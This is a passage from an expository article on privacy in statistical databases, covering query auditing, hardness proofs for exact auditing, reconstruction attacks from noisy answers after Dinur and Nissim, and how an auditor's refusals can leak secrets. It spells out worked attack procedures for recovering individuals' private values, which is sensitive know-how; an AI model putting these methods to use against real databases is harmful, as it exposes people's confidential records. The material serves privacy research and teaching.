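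Some knowledge doesn't fit into a row. Lipton and Wong (1984) pointed out that an expert on a population may know that one characteristic determines another, and that anyone can draw conclusions from commonly known facts. To deal with these threats, they suggested that security managers randomly sample databases on similar populations and use expert systems. Chin and Ozsoyoglu had proposed a larger design that would keep a profile of what each group of users knew from earlier answers and from elsewhere. As far as Adam and Wortmann knew, nobody had built the full design by 1989.

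Users may also know less than Audit Expert assumes. To set up the equations, an attacker must know exactly which people each total covers, and Adam and Wortmann thought this rare in practice. They may be right about outsiders querying a hospital database, but their argument is weaker for an employer's database, because colleagues usually know one another's departments and positions.

Changes to the data are a problem because the log may describe people who are no longer in the database. *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) shows why the system can't simply delete the column of someone who leaves. If Lord left the college and the system removed his column from the reduced record, each row would have a single 1, and the system would wrongly treat the other three salaries as revealed.

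Deleting a column can also hide a real disclosure. Suppose the system had answered only one question, about Adams, Dodd and Lord, before Lord left. With Lord's column gone, a new question about Adams and Dodd would look like a repeat. The system would answer it, and the difference between the two totals would be Lord's salary. The system therefore has to keep the columns of people who have left, so the log of even a small database can grow without limit.

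Chin and Ozsoyoglu restricted Audit Expert to databases that don't change. For databases divided into fixed blocks, they suggested holding back additions and deletions until a block had at least two, so that no change in a total would reflect only one person's data. They also suggested adding dummy records to blocks with only one member. But delays make the statistics out of date, and dummy records distort averages. Shieh and Lin later found that Audit Expert can safely shrink its log by discarding the columns of people who have left, once no chain of answered questions connects them to anyone still in the database.

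### The 1989 verdict

Adam and Wortmann compared the methods then available. They found that limiting overlap withholds a very large amount of harmless information and still allows exact compromise unless the system severely restricts the number of questions. Auditing prevents exact compromise and withholds less. However, it doesn't prevent partial compromise, and they thought it required too much computing to be practical except for a centralized database on its own computer, with few users and one confidential attribute. They still considered it "too early to eliminate auditing completely from consideration".

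For databases that change and answer questions immediately, they preferred methods that add random errors. None of the methods they reviewed prevented both exact and partial compromise, and they agreed with the statistician Tore Dalenius that researchers should stop trying to do so. Dalenius had argued in 1977 that eliminating disclosure might be possible only by eliminating statistics. They instead wanted systems that prevented exact compromise and let the administrator decide how many questions it should take to get a good estimate of someone's value.

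## Proofs that exact auditing is intractable, 1986–2008

Audit Expert can check a new question in about *n*² steps because it assumes each value can be any number. Much confidential information is more restricted. For example, a patient either has a disease or doesn't, so a count of patients with the disease is a sum of zeros and ones. Between 1986 and 2008, computer scientists proved that there is no fast general method for exactly auditing such counts, or some mixtures of questions about ordinary numbers, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong.

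### What changes when every value is 0 or 1

Shmatikov's disease example, with four people and three answers, is small enough to work through by hand. The answers are *x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *z* = 1. The last two give *y* = 1 − *z* and *x* = 1 − *z*. Substituting these into the first gives *w* = 2*z* − 1, so choosing *z* settles everything else:

| *z* | *x* | *y* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
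| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 5 |

All four rows fit the answers, and no column has the same value throughout. So if the values can be any real numbers, the answers don't determine anyone's value, and Audit Expert would release all three. But if every value has to be 0 or 1, *z* can't be 0, because *w* would be −1. So *z* must be 1, which gives *x* = *y* = 0 and *w* = 1, and the questioner learns all four values.

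The questioner can pin down all four people's values only by knowing that they are whole numbers. If the questioner knew only that each value lay between 0 and 1, *z* could be anything from 0.5 to 1, *x* and *y* anything from 0 to 0.5, and *w* anything from 0 to 1.

For such data, an auditor could check every possible database and keep the ones that fit the answers. There are 16 possible databases for four people and about a million for 20, but for 300 people there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A practical auditor for a large database would need a faster method.

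### NP-hard and coNP-hard problems

Computer scientists call a method fast, or "polynomial-time", if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check fast. One NP problem is deciding whether any database fits a given list of counts, since a database that fits is itself the proof.

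A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. The question "do these answers reveal Dodd's value?" is in coNP, because two databases that fit the answers but give Dodd different values prove that her value isn't revealed. Proving that the answers do reveal it seems to require ruling out every database in which her value is different.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. CoNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. Nobody knows a fast method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). The difference between the two classes doesn't matter to an auditor, because a method that can quickly tell when there is a breach can also quickly tell when there isn't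 one.

### Counts of patients

In *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000), Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved the central result, that deciding whether the answers determine anyone's value is coNP-complete when every value is 0 or 1 and questions can ask for the sum over any group. Jonsson and Krokhin gave their own short proof for the version that asks whether the answers determine one particular person's value, in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (2008).

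Jonsson and Krokhin's proof starts from an NP-complete puzzle. The task is to decide, given a list of trios of people, whether some of the people can be chosen so that every trio contains exactly one chosen person. Each trio becomes a question with the answer 1, so a solution to the puzzle is a database that fits the answers. They add a person who appears in no question. If the puzzle has a solution, this person's value could be either 0 or 1, so it is safe. If the puzzle has no solution, no database fits the answers, and their definition treats every value as revealed.

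A real auditor never sees a list of answers that no database fits, because its own database always fits them. The proof needs only a small change to cover real databases: the extra person is put into every question. Suppose Dodd is the only person at the college with a certain illness, and someone asks how many people are ill in various groups, each made up of Dodd and three colleagues. Every answer is 1. If Dodd were healthy, each trio of colleagues would have to contain exactly one ill person, which would solve the puzzle. The answers therefore reveal Dodd's illness if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

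For example, suppose the trios are all those that can be formed from Adams, Baker, Cook and Engel. If only one of the four were ill, the trio without that person would contain nobody who was ill. If two or more were ill, some trio would contain at least two of them. The puzzle therefore has no solution, so Dodd must be ill. This is easy to work out for four colleagues, but an auditor that could always quickly decide whether such a puzzle has a solution, even with hundreds of colleagues and trios, would have a fast method for every problem in NP.

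### Sums mixed with maximums

Chin, one of Audit Expert's designers, had already proved in 1986 that exact auditing is NP-hard for real-valued data, not just yes-or-no data, when questions can ask for both sums and maximums.

Sums and maximums are each easy to audit alone. Audit Expert handles sums, and Shmatikov gives a test for maximums from Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose the college reports that the higher salary of Adams and Engel is $20,000, and that of Engel and Baker is $18,000. Each person earns at most the lowest maximum reported for any group they belong to, which is $20,000 for Adams and $18,000 for the other two. A group's maximum reveals a salary if only one member could earn that much. Adams must therefore earn $20,000, but either Engel or Baker could be the one earning $18,000.

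A questioner who can ask for both sums and maximums can recreate yes-or-no data. If Adams and Baker earn $35,000 together and the higher of their salaries is $20,000, then one earns $20,000 and the other $15,000. The salaries could have been any numbers, but now the only unknown is whether Adams earns more than Baker. The questioner can set up many such pairs and then ask for sums that include one person from each of several pairs. Auditing those answers is at least as hard as auditing counts of patients.

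### Which questions are easy to audit

Auditing can be easy even for counts if the groups are restricted. Kleinberg and colleagues found a fast method for one-dimensional ranges, such as all patients between two ages, but proved that the problem is hard for two-dimensional ranges, such as limits on both age and income.

Li and colleagues extended the one-dimensional result to any whole numbers with known limits. Their method uses linear programming, which finds the smallest and largest value that a quantity can take under given equations and limits. It is fast when it allows fractions, but it can then give misleading results for whole numbers, like the upper limit of 0.5 for *x* in the four-person example. Li and colleagues proved that this never happens with one-dimensional ranges, where the smallest and largest values are always whole numbers. The groups in the example can't all be ranges,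 because *z* would have to stand between *x* and *y*, and a range containing *x*, *y* and *w* would then include *z*.

Jonsson and Krokhin looked for a general dividing line, for attributes with a finite list of possible values. An auditor can test whether the answers reveal Dodd's value by setting it to each possibility in turn and checking whether any database still fits. If that check is fast for a given type of question, then so is auditing. They proved that the converse also holds if the auditor has to detect every degree of narrowing down, and not only exact compromise. Some of their examples are:

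| Questions | Possible values | Exact auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximums only, or minimums only | Any finite list | Easy |
| Maximums and minimums together | 0 or 1 | Hard |
| Sums or ordinary averages | 0 or 1 | Hard |
| Whether a sum is odd or even | 0 or 1 | Easy |
| Geometric means | 0 or 1 | Easy |
| Geometric means | 1 or 2 | Hard |

The last two rows show that what a geometric mean discloses can depend on the possible values. The geometric mean of *m* values is the *m*th root of their product. If the values are zeros and ones, it shows only whether anyone in the group has a 0. If they are ones and twos, it shows how many people have a 2, just as a count would. For example, a geometric mean of ∛2 for a group of three shows that exactly one person has a 2.

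Medians of zeros and ones are also hard to audit, although the proof in a preprint of the paper needs a repair. The proof uses medians of three people's values, which are easy to audit. A median of 0 means only that no two of the three people have a 1, and a computer can check conditions on pairs quickly. The argument works with medians of five people's values.

Detecting partial compromise can be harder than detecting exact compromise. For attributes with three possible values, Jonsson and Krokhin constructed a class of questions for which an auditor can quickly tell whether the answers reveal someone's value, but deciding whether the answers narrow it down to two possibilities is coNP-complete.

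The 2008 division of auditing into easy and hard cases depended partly on a conjecture. The proof for the easy cases did not need it, but the proof that auditing is coNP-complete in all other cases relied on the conjecture that every problem of fitting values to constraints of fixed types is either in P or NP-complete. At the time, mathematicians had proved this only for attributes with up to three values. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved the full conjecture in 2017, so the division no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

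### From finished lists to live decisions

These theorems are about offline auditors, but exact online auditing isn't much easier, even though an online auditor has to check only one more answer after a history already known to be safe. An exact auditor denies a question only when the answer would cause a compromise. Anyone with a fast, exact online auditor could give it a finished list one question at a time, and it would deny a question if and only if the list contained a breach. This would take at most one fast decision per question, so the offline problem would be fast too. Xiong, in *Statistical Databases*, a set of lecture slides, accordingly rules out a polynomial-time auditor for mixed sums and maximums unless P = NP.

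The argument that online auditing is intractable applies only to exact auditors handling the hard types of question. Audit Expert, for example, is a fast online auditor for sums of unbounded values. An auditor that may deny safe questions can be fast for any type of question, since it could deny them all. The practical issue is how many safe questions a fast auditor has to deny.

Audit Expert can decide whether to answer a question without looking at the values, but Shmatikov points out that this can't work for yes-or-no data, recorded as zeros and ones. The count for any group might equal the group's size, which would reveal that everyone in it has a 1. An auditor that ignored the values would have to refuse every question, so it has to look at them, and its refusals can then reveal them.

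### Answering only when safety is easy to prove

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a cautious auditor for yes-or-no data. It answers a question only if every person would still have a partner with the opposite value who has been included in exactly the same questions. Swapping the two partners' values would leave every answer unchanged, so a questioner who knows only the answers cannot tell which of them has the 1, and no exact compromise is possible.

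The auditor does refuse some safe questions. Suppose Adams and Cook have a disease and Baker and Dodd don't. The auditor releases the count for Adams and Baker, which is 1, and the count for Cook and Dodd, also 1. Someone then asks for the count for Adams and Dodd. The answer, again 1, would be safe because all three counts also fit a database in which only Baker and Dodd are ill. But the auditor refuses, because answering would leave no two people in exactly the same set of answered questions.

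The rule is especially restrictive when a disease is rare. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have it. The questions divide patients into sets whose members have always appeared together. Each set must contain at least one patient with the disease, so there can be at most ten sets. Every answer is a total for one or more whole sets, so the hospital can release at most ten independent counts. Audit Expert allows up to 999 independent totals when values are unbounded.

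Li and colleagues adapted the rule to other numbers by requiring partners' values to differ by at least a chosen amount, so that it also protects against close estimates. The auditor keeps a list of possible partners for each person. Answering a question removes every pair with one member inside the group the question covers and one outside, so the auditor refuses if this would leave someone without a partner. Checking a question takes about *n*² steps, as with Audit Expert.

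They also describe auditors that search for databases that fit the answers. Once the search finds two that differ enough about a person, that person is safe, and the auditor can stop without finding the full range of possible values. If time runs out first, it refuses to answer. A system can run several cautious checks in turn and answer as soon as one succeeds, which reduces unnecessary refusals without allowing any breaches.

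An "optimistic" auditor instead lets some breaches through. For example, it might treat whole-number data as if fractions were possible, because it can then use linear programming, which is fast. In the four-person example, it would find that every value could still vary, and would release answers that reveal all four. The argument for this approach is that an attacker would find the hard cases as difficult as the auditor does. Li and colleagues consider the approach dangerous because it is usually hard to know what an attacker can't compute.

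### Batches of SQL queries

Many databases also return individual records, usually in response to queries in the language SQL. A hospital might forbid users to connect patients' names with their diagnoses, and later want to know whether a batch of queries it had answered made this possible. Earlier researchers had studied whether a single SQL query revealed forbidden information, and Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) extended this to batches. They compared "semantic" auditing, which takes the database's contents into account, with "syntactic" auditing, which judges the queries independently of the contents. They found a polynomial-time algorithm for semantic auditing but proved that syntactic auditing, which they considered more desirable, is NP-hard.

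Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, then compared several definitions of a suspicious batch of queries. The definitions differ in the disclosures they are guaranteed to catch and in how hard they are to check. One, "weak syntactic suspiciousness", allows an efficient auditor for a large class of queries whose conditions are joined by AND. With a suitable set of forbidden data, this auditor can detect disclosures that link individuals to their private attributes. It can also work online, checking each query before the database answers it.

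### Worst cases and practical ones

A hardness proof shows that no fast method can solve every case, but typical cases may still be easy. Li and colleagues reported in 2002 that software could commonly solve the whole-number problems that arise in auditing, even with hundreds or thousands of unknowns and constraints. They concluded that exact auditing was feasible for small and medium-sized databases. The cases in the hardness proofs come from puzzles, and researchers asking about age groups or treatments may never produce anything like them, but an attacker can deliberately choose difficult questions.

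Li and colleagues pointed out that faster software also helps attackers more than it helps auditors. An attacker can spend days on one set of answers, but an online auditor has to check every user's questions before replying. Li and colleagues therefore thought exact auditing impractical for large online systems with many users.

A polynomial-time method can also be too slow to use. For real numbers with known limits, Li and colleagues' method solves two linear programming problems for each person. Their upper bound on its running time is proportional to *n*<sup>5.5</sup> for each question in the history, compared with *n*² for Audit Expert. For 1,000 people, *n*<sup>5.5</sup> is about 30 billion times *n*², although linear programming is usually much faster than its worst case. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes the existing methods for such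 data as needing a lot of time and storage.

The hardness results also depend on P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in early December 2026. If P equals NP, every hard case described here has a polynomial-time exact auditor, but its running time might grow with too high a power of *n* to be practical.

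## Reconstruction from approximate answers, 2003–2008

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding errors too small to spoil research often hides almost nobody from someone who can ask enough questions. Such errors had seemed to be an alternative to exact auditing, which for counts of patients has to be slow or refuse many harmless questions. With errors added, the system could answer almost everything, and a differencing attack was expected to fail because subtracting one inaccurate total from another gives an even less accurate difference. The hope was that these small errors would still be large enough to hide any one person.

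### Random sample queries

The random sample queries that Denning proposed in 1980 show why the hope was reasonable. To answer a question, the system keeps each record in the query set with a fixed probability *p* and calculates the result from the records it keeps. For a group of *s* people, the typical relative error in a count is √((1 − *p*)/(*ps*)). With *p* = 0.9375, the highest value Denning tested, this is below 1 percent for any group of more than 667. The sample depends on the wording of the question, so repeating a question gives the same answer and doesn't help average the error away.

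Trackers stopped working. In simulated attacks with *p* = 0.9375, the attacker's estimate of a frequency that covered one person was wrong by an average of 222 percent in a database of 100 records and 759 percent in a database of 1,000. The padding added errors equivalent to several people, which were too large for the attacker to isolate the one person they were looking for.

An attacker could still reword the question. "Men" and "men, plus any pregnant men" describe the same people but produce different samples. Denning calculated that about 100 such rewordings would give the count for a group of 100 to within one person. With a tracker covering half of a database of 20,000, estimating one salary to within 10 percent would take more than 85,000. She thought needing so many questions would stop someone working by hand, but conceded that a computer might generate them. As a remedy, she suggested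 choosing the sample according to who is in the group instead of how the question describes it.

These figures apply to an attacker who targets one person and reduces the error in one number at a time. An attacker can also query thousands of different groups and use all the answers together to learn about everyone at once.

### A database of bits

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) reduced the problem to a string of *n* bits, one for each person. As with the counts of patients, a bit is 1 if the person has some secret attribute and 0 otherwise, and the true answer to a question is the number of ones in a group. The system may give any answer within *E* of the truth. The results hold however the system chooses its errors, so they cover both rounding and random noise of up to *E*.

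The attacker's aim is to recover nearly all the bits. Later papers call a system "blatantly non-private" if it allows this.

A real database would not let people ask about an arbitrary list of names, but the attack doesn't require this, as Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020). The attacker already knows some harmless details about each person, and asks how many people whose details have a certain property also have the secret attribute. If no two people have the same details, a suitable property can select any group. For instance, a condition on the digits of a patient number can select a group that is effectively random.

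### Trying every possible database

Suppose first that the system answers a question about each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible subsets. The attacker collects the answers, then searches the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible databases for one whose sums are all within *E* of the answers. The search always succeeds, because the true database passes this test.

The search may stop at a database other than the true one, but the two can differ in at most 4*E* places. Some people may have a 1 in the true database and a 0 in the attacker's. The attacker asked about every possible group, so the system answered a question about exactly these people, and the attacker does not need to know who they are. Their true sum is the size of the group, and their sum in the attacker's database is 0. Both sums are within *E* of the system's answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same argument applies to the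 people who have a 0 in the true database and a 1 in the attacker's, which brings the total to at most 4*E*.

For 10,000 patients and errors of up to 500, the attacker gets at least 8,000 patients right. How much this reveals depends on how common the disease is. If it affects one patient in ten, guessing that everybody is healthy would get 9,000 right without any queries. The bound is more worrying when *E* is smaller. With errors of up to 50, the attacker gets at least 9,800 right.

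Nobody can ask 2<sup>10,000</sup> questions, a number with 3,011 digits. But the result still rules out safely publishing a table that gives accurate answers to every question, because an attacker could use those answers too. Many researchers wanted such a table. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, report that statisticians often plead for a "noisy table", which would let them work out accurate answers to questions they haven't thought of yet.

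### Linear programming

Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical. It has three steps:

1. Ask about random groups, including each person in each group with probability one half. The 2003 version needs on the order of *n*(log *n*)² questions, or roughly 1.8 million for 10,000 people.
2. Find a number between 0 and 1 for each person, such that the sums of these numbers are all within *E* of the answers. Linear programming does this fast.
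3. Round each number to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

A small case shows how inaccurate answers can still pin people down. Suppose again that Adams and Cook have a disease and that Baker and Dodd don't. The attacker knows only that each answer is off by at most 1, and asks three questions:

| Group | True count | Answer given | What the attacker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Cook | 2 | 3 | At least two are ill |
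| Adams, Cook, Dodd | 2 | 3 | At least two are ill |
| Adams, Baker, Dodd | 1 | 0 | At most one is ill |

There are 16 possible databases for four people. Although every answer is wrong, the first narrows the possibilities to eight, the second to six, and the third to only the true database.

Linear programming finds the four people's values without listing the possibilities. The variables *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for those values, in alphabetical order by name. Since *c* is at most 1, the first two answers give *a* + *b* ≥ 1 and *a* + *d* ≥ 1. Adding these gives 2*a* + *b* + *d* ≥ 2. The third answer gives *a* + *b* + *d* ≤ 1, and subtracting it leaves *a* ≥ 1. So Adams is ill, *b* and *d* must be 0, and *c* must be 1.

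The attacker was lucky here, because each error was as large as it could be and pointed in a helpful direction. If the system had given the true counts, 11 of the 16 databases would have remained possible. In a large database, the attack doesn't depend on the errors happening to help the attacker.

### Why random groups are enough

Suppose a candidate database is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 people. A random group contains about half of those 1,000. Some of these mistakes raise the candidate's sum and others lower it, so they partly cancel, but seldom exactly. Even when the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the candidate's sum typically differs from the true sum by √1,000/2, or about 16.

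Now suppose *E* is 5. The candidate can pass a question only if its sum is within 10 of the true sum, which happens slightly less than half the time. Its chance of passing 20,000 questions is therefore less than 1 in 2<sup>20,000</sup>. Candidates with more mistakes are even less likely to pass, and there are only 2<sup>10,000</sup> candidates, so almost certainly none with 1,000 or more mistakes will pass.

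This covers databases of zeros and ones. The linear program also allows fractions, and the proof can use a fine grid of fractional candidates to represent the infinitely many possibilities. A fraction that rounds to the wrong bit is at least one half away from the right one, so if the result is badly wrong, a random query is still likely to expose the error in its sums.

More generally, the sums from a candidate with *k* mistakes are typically off by about √*k*/2. This exceeds 2*E* when *k* is greater than 16*E*², so the number of mistakes that can go unnoticed grows with the square of the error. If *E* is much smaller than √*n*, then 16*E*² is a small fraction of *n*, and the attacker recovers nearly everything.

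### The threshold at √*n*

Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, give an explicit bound for a later version of the attack, which also comes to 16*E*² mistakes. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, and the bound works out as follows:

| Largest error in any answer | Most people the attacker can get wrong | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | At least 99.4% |
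| 5 | 400 | At least 96% |
| 7 | 784 | At least 92% |
| 25 | 10,000 | No guarantee |

An error of 7 in a count of about 2,500 is less than 0.3%, which few researchers would notice. The guarantee stops holding well before *E* reaches 100, because the threshold describes how the necessary error grows with *n*, not an exact cut-off.

The attacker can also make up for larger errors by asking more questions. According to the survey, an attack with *m* random questions can succeed against errors of up to a constant times √(*n* log(*m*/*n*)). Such attacks range from the one with a few questions per person to the exhaustive attack, which tolerates errors proportional to *n*.

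Dinur and Nissim also showed that the threshold is close to the best possible, by constructing systems that protect privacy with errors of about √*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose each of the 10,000 bits came from a coin toss, and the system answers every question with half the size of the group. For groups chosen without knowledge of the bits, a million answers would almost certainly all be within 300 of the truth. Yet they reveal nothing about anyone, because they depend only on group size.

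An error of √*n* matters less as databases grow, since it is 1 percent of 10,000 people but only 0.1 percent of a million. It is also about as large as the sampling error that researchers usually have to accept anyway.

Denning's random sample queries give errors of this order, since the errors grow with the square root of the group's size, but the number of answers an attacker needs also depends on the constant. Suppose half of the 10,000 patients have the disease, and an attacker asks how many people in random halves of the database have it. About 2,500 patients fit each question, so with *p* = 0.9375 the typical error is √(2,500/15), or about 13. The attacker could combine the answers using least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting many inaccurate measurements at once. A rough calculation suggests that 20,000 answers would be enough to estimate each person's bit with a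 typical error of 0.26, and rounding would then give the right bit for about 97 percent of patients. Denning thought that more than four times as many questions were necessary to estimate one salary, although her example used a larger database. With *p* = 0.5 the errors are about four times as large, and the attacker would need about 160,000 questions for the same accuracy.

### Questioners with limited time

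Smaller errors can protect privacy if the attacker can ask fewer questions. Dinur and Nissim described a system that preserves privacy with errors of about √*T* against attackers whose running time is at most *T*. Changing one person's bit changes each answer by at most 1. An attacker looking for this change can average over *T* answers, which reduces the random errors by a factor of about √*T*. If the errors start at √*T*, the averaged error is still about 1, as large as the change.

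For a database of a million people and an attacker limited to 10,000 steps, this means errors of about 100 instead of 1,000. But the system's designers have to know the limit in advance, and the error grows with the number of questions the system allows. This idea led towards differential privacy.

### How far the theorem reaches

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that the theory doesn't mean attackers can uniquely reconstruct every database, because many different databases may fit the same statistics. <br>

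*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* is right about that when a system releases only a few figures, or very inaccurate ones. But when the theorem's conditions hold, every database that fits the released figures is nearly the same as the true one, so an attacker who picks the wrong one still gets most of the data right.

The risk of reconstruction also depends on the kind of question. Cohen and colleagues note that counts of people who share several attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can be enough for reconstruction. For histograms and counts of everyone below some threshold, a system can protect privacy with errors well below √*n*.

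An error above √*n* does not make a system private either. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes a random half of the records and answers from the rest. Attackers can only guess the deleted bits, so they cannot reliably recover much more than three quarters of the total. But the system may reveal everything about the people whose records it kept.

### Answers that are wildly wrong

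Dinur and Nissim's linear program needs every answer to be within *E*, so a system might try to defeat it by mixing in a few absurd answers. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2007 that this fails unless the absurd answers are common. Their attack asks for sums in which each person's bit has a random weight drawn from a bell curve. It then finds the database that minimizes the sum of the absolute discrepancies, without requiring any particular answer to fit. It recovers nearly all the bits if fewer than about 23.9 percent of the answers are arbitrarily wrong and the errors in the rest are well below √*n*.

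The figure of 23.9 percent comes from the bell curve. If someone corrupts some answers to make a false database look right, the false database fits those answers better than the true one does, but it fits the uncorrupted answers worse. The amounts by which the two databases' sums differ follow a bell curve, and the largest 23.9 percent of these amounts make up half of their total. Corrupting a smaller share of the answers therefore can't make the false database fit better overall, but with a larger share the corrupter can make the linear program return any database they choose.

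An attacker with unlimited computing time needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate. Half is not enough, because a system could answer half the questions from the true database and the other half from a copy with every bit reversed, and nobody could tell which database was the true one. With only half the answers accurate, the attacker can still produce a short list of databases, one of which is nearly right.

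Random noise is easier to overcome than deliberate corruption. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the linear program works even when only a small fixed share of the answers is accurate. Dwork and colleagues concluded that a system adding such noise needs errors of around √*n* on almost every answer to prevent reconstruction.

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) compared the two linear programs in simulations with bell-curve noise. Unlike the 2007 version, the 2003 version requires the attacker to guess the largest error. When the guess was 2.5 times the typical error, the 2003 program found no database that fitted the answers in half of the runs with 1,850 questions. Larger guesses avoided this problem but made the reconstruction less accurate.

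Theorists still use the 2007 guarantee. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) uses it to prove a minimum error for private counts of distinct items, even if each count in a series only has to be accurate on its own.

### Fewer questions and less computation

Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, replaced the random groups with *n* carefully chosen ones and eliminated the need for linear programming. For Adams, Baker, Cook and Dodd, the groups are all four people and the three pairs that include Adams. Adding the sums for the three pairs counts Adams three times and everyone else once. Subtracting the sum for all four leaves twice Adams's bit. Similar formulas give the other three bits.

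Suppose that Adams and Cook are ill, as before, and the system adds errors of up to 0.3:

| Group | True count | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 2 | 2.2 |
| Adams, Cook | 2 | 1.7 |
| Adams, Baker | 1 | 1.2 |
| Adams, Dodd | 1 | 0.9 |

The estimate for Adams is (1.7 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 2.2)/2 = 0.8. The formulas give 0.4 for Baker, 0.9 for Cook and 0.1 for Dodd. Rounding each estimate to the nearest whole number gives the correct value for all four.

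The same pattern works whenever *n* is a power of two, and if it isn't, the attacker can add imaginary people with a bit of 0 until it is. The squared errors of the estimates add up to at most 9*E*², however many people there are. A bit rounds the wrong way only if its estimate is off by at least one half, which adds at least a quarter to that total, so the attacker gets at most 36*E*² bits wrong. If the attacker also asks about everyone outside each group, the number of questions roughly doubles and the bound falls to the survey's 16*E*².

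The calculation takes about *n* log *n* steps, compared with a worst case of about *n*<sup>5</sup>(log *n*)<sup>4</sup> for the 2003 attack. It is also deterministic, so it cannot fail by chance.

Dwork and Yekhanin's second attack targets one person at a time, and the number of questions it needs doesn't depend on the size of the database. It works even if nearly half of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided the others are very accurate. The attacker wants the answer to a question that gives weight only to the target, but a direct answer might be corrupt. The attacker therefore asks *p* − 1 other questions, where *p* is a prime number, with weights that vary along a random curve passing through the desired question. When the true answers are divided by *p*, the remainders follow a quadratic formula. The attacker finds a quadratic that fits most of the answers and calculates its value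 at the desired question.

If 60 percent of all possible answers are accurate to within 13, an attacker who asks about 2,000 questions can learn a chosen person's bit with a probability of at least three quarters. Repeating the attack raises that probability. Dwork and Yekhanin say the weakest aspect of the result is that the errors must be tiny compared with the weights in the questions, which here run up to about 2,000.

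Later work has looked at secrets that are real numbers rather than bits. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (Filmus, Moran and Nesterova, 2026) considers *d* unknown numbers and questions that ask for a weighted sum of them, where the squared weights add up to 1. If every answer is within *δ* of the truth, the best guarantee an attacker can approach is an estimate within √(2*d*/(*d* + 1)) × *δ* of the true values, or about 1.41*δ* when *d* is large. The number of questions needed to get close to that limit grows exponentially with *d*.

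### What an auditor would miss

An auditor that looks only for exactly determined values does not protect against these attacks. If a system adds bell-curve noise to every answer, any database could have produced any set of answers, because the noise has no upper limit, although most databases are extremely unlikely to have done so. The answers therefore never determine anyone's value exactly, and the auditor approves every question. Yet in Cohen and Nissim's simulations with 100 people and a typical error of 4, the attacker recovered more than 99 percent of the bits after 2,050 questions. A laptop solved each linear program in less than four seconds.

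Limiting the noise doesn't necessarily help the auditor. Suppose a system's stated error limit is 5, but its errors never exceed 4, and the questioner doesn't know this. Changing any one person's bit would move each true sum by at most 1, so every answer would still be within 5 of the true sum. Each person's bit could therefore still be 0 or 1, and the auditor again has no grounds to refuse. With 10,000 people, an attacker can still get at least 9,600 of the bits right.

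Checking for the first victim doesn't work well either. Dwork and Yekhanin point out that the attacks that recover the whole database are all-or-nothing. The attacker asks a number of questions proportional to *n* before learning anything, then learns most of the bits together. Each question looks harmless because it covers about half the database and one person's bit barely affects the answer.

An auditor could run the attack before each answer and refuse once the reconstruction became too accurate. It would have to measure accuracy against the real records, so a questioner who knew this rule and ran the same attack could infer from a refusal that the reconstruction was nearly right.

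## Denials that reveal the secret, and auditors that avoid it, 2003–2013

If an auditor refuses exactly those questions whose answers would be unsafe, anyone who knows this rule can learn from a refusal. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) gives an example with three private numbers. Someone asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The same person then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses to answer. The largest can't be less than 5, or the sum would be less than 15. If it were more than 5, say 7, the answer would be safe, because nobody could tell which of the numbers was the 7. So the largest must be 5, which means all three numbers are 5.

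The auditor's decision on the second question leaks information because it depended on the true maximum, which the questioner didn't have. If that maximum had been 7, the auditor would have decided differently. An offline auditor can safely use the same test, because it examines a finished list and refuses nothing. In a doctoral thesis, Kenthapadi (2006) writes that earlier researchers had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of their auditors to compromise a large fraction of the people in a database.

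Refusals can cause partial compromise too. Shmatikov describes an auditor that must not let anyone pin down any of a set of numbers between 0 and 100 to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be at most 1 or both at least 99. It then gives the sum of the second and third numbers as 50. The second number therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

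### Learning many values from refusals

Kenthapadi and colleagues also describe attacks on whole databases. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, all with different salaries, and its auditor gives the highest salary in any group unless the answer would reveal what a particular employee earns. The attacker divides the employees into groups of four and asks for the highest salary in each.

Suppose an attacker learns that the highest salary in a group of four is $90,000, then asks for the highest salary among the first three members. If the fourth member earns the $90,000, the true answer is lower and would reveal this, so the auditor refuses. The attacker can infer the same fact from the refusal. Otherwise the auditor answers $90,000 again, and the attacker asks about the first two members. A refusal now means that the third member earns the $90,000.

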